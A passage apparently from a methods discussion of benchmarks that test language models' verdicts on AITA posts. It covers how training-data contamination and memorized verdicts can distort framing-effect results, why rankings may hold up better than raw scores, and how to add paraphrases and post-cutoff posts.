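Until someone runs such a comparison, readers should check the dates of a benchmark's posts against the training cutoff of each model tested. Steady verdicts on posts from 2020 are weak evidence that a 2026 model would be steady on new posts. A large framing effect on old posts isn't necessarily a lower bound on the model's susceptibility to framing either, since lost recall and stored labels can both exaggerate the effect.

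Rankings may be more reliable than scores. When Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original and on paraphrased exam questions, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination had affected the models about equally. It may not do so on AITA posts, because a large model has probably memorized more verdicts than a small one. Rankings are therefore most reliable among models with similar sizes and training cutoffs.

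Researchers who already have a framing benchmark could improve it with little extra work by adding a neutral paraphrase of every post and about 250 matched posts from after the newest model's training cutoff. Without an older model as a control, they couldn't attribute a gap between old and new posts to memory, but they would learn whether there is a large gap.
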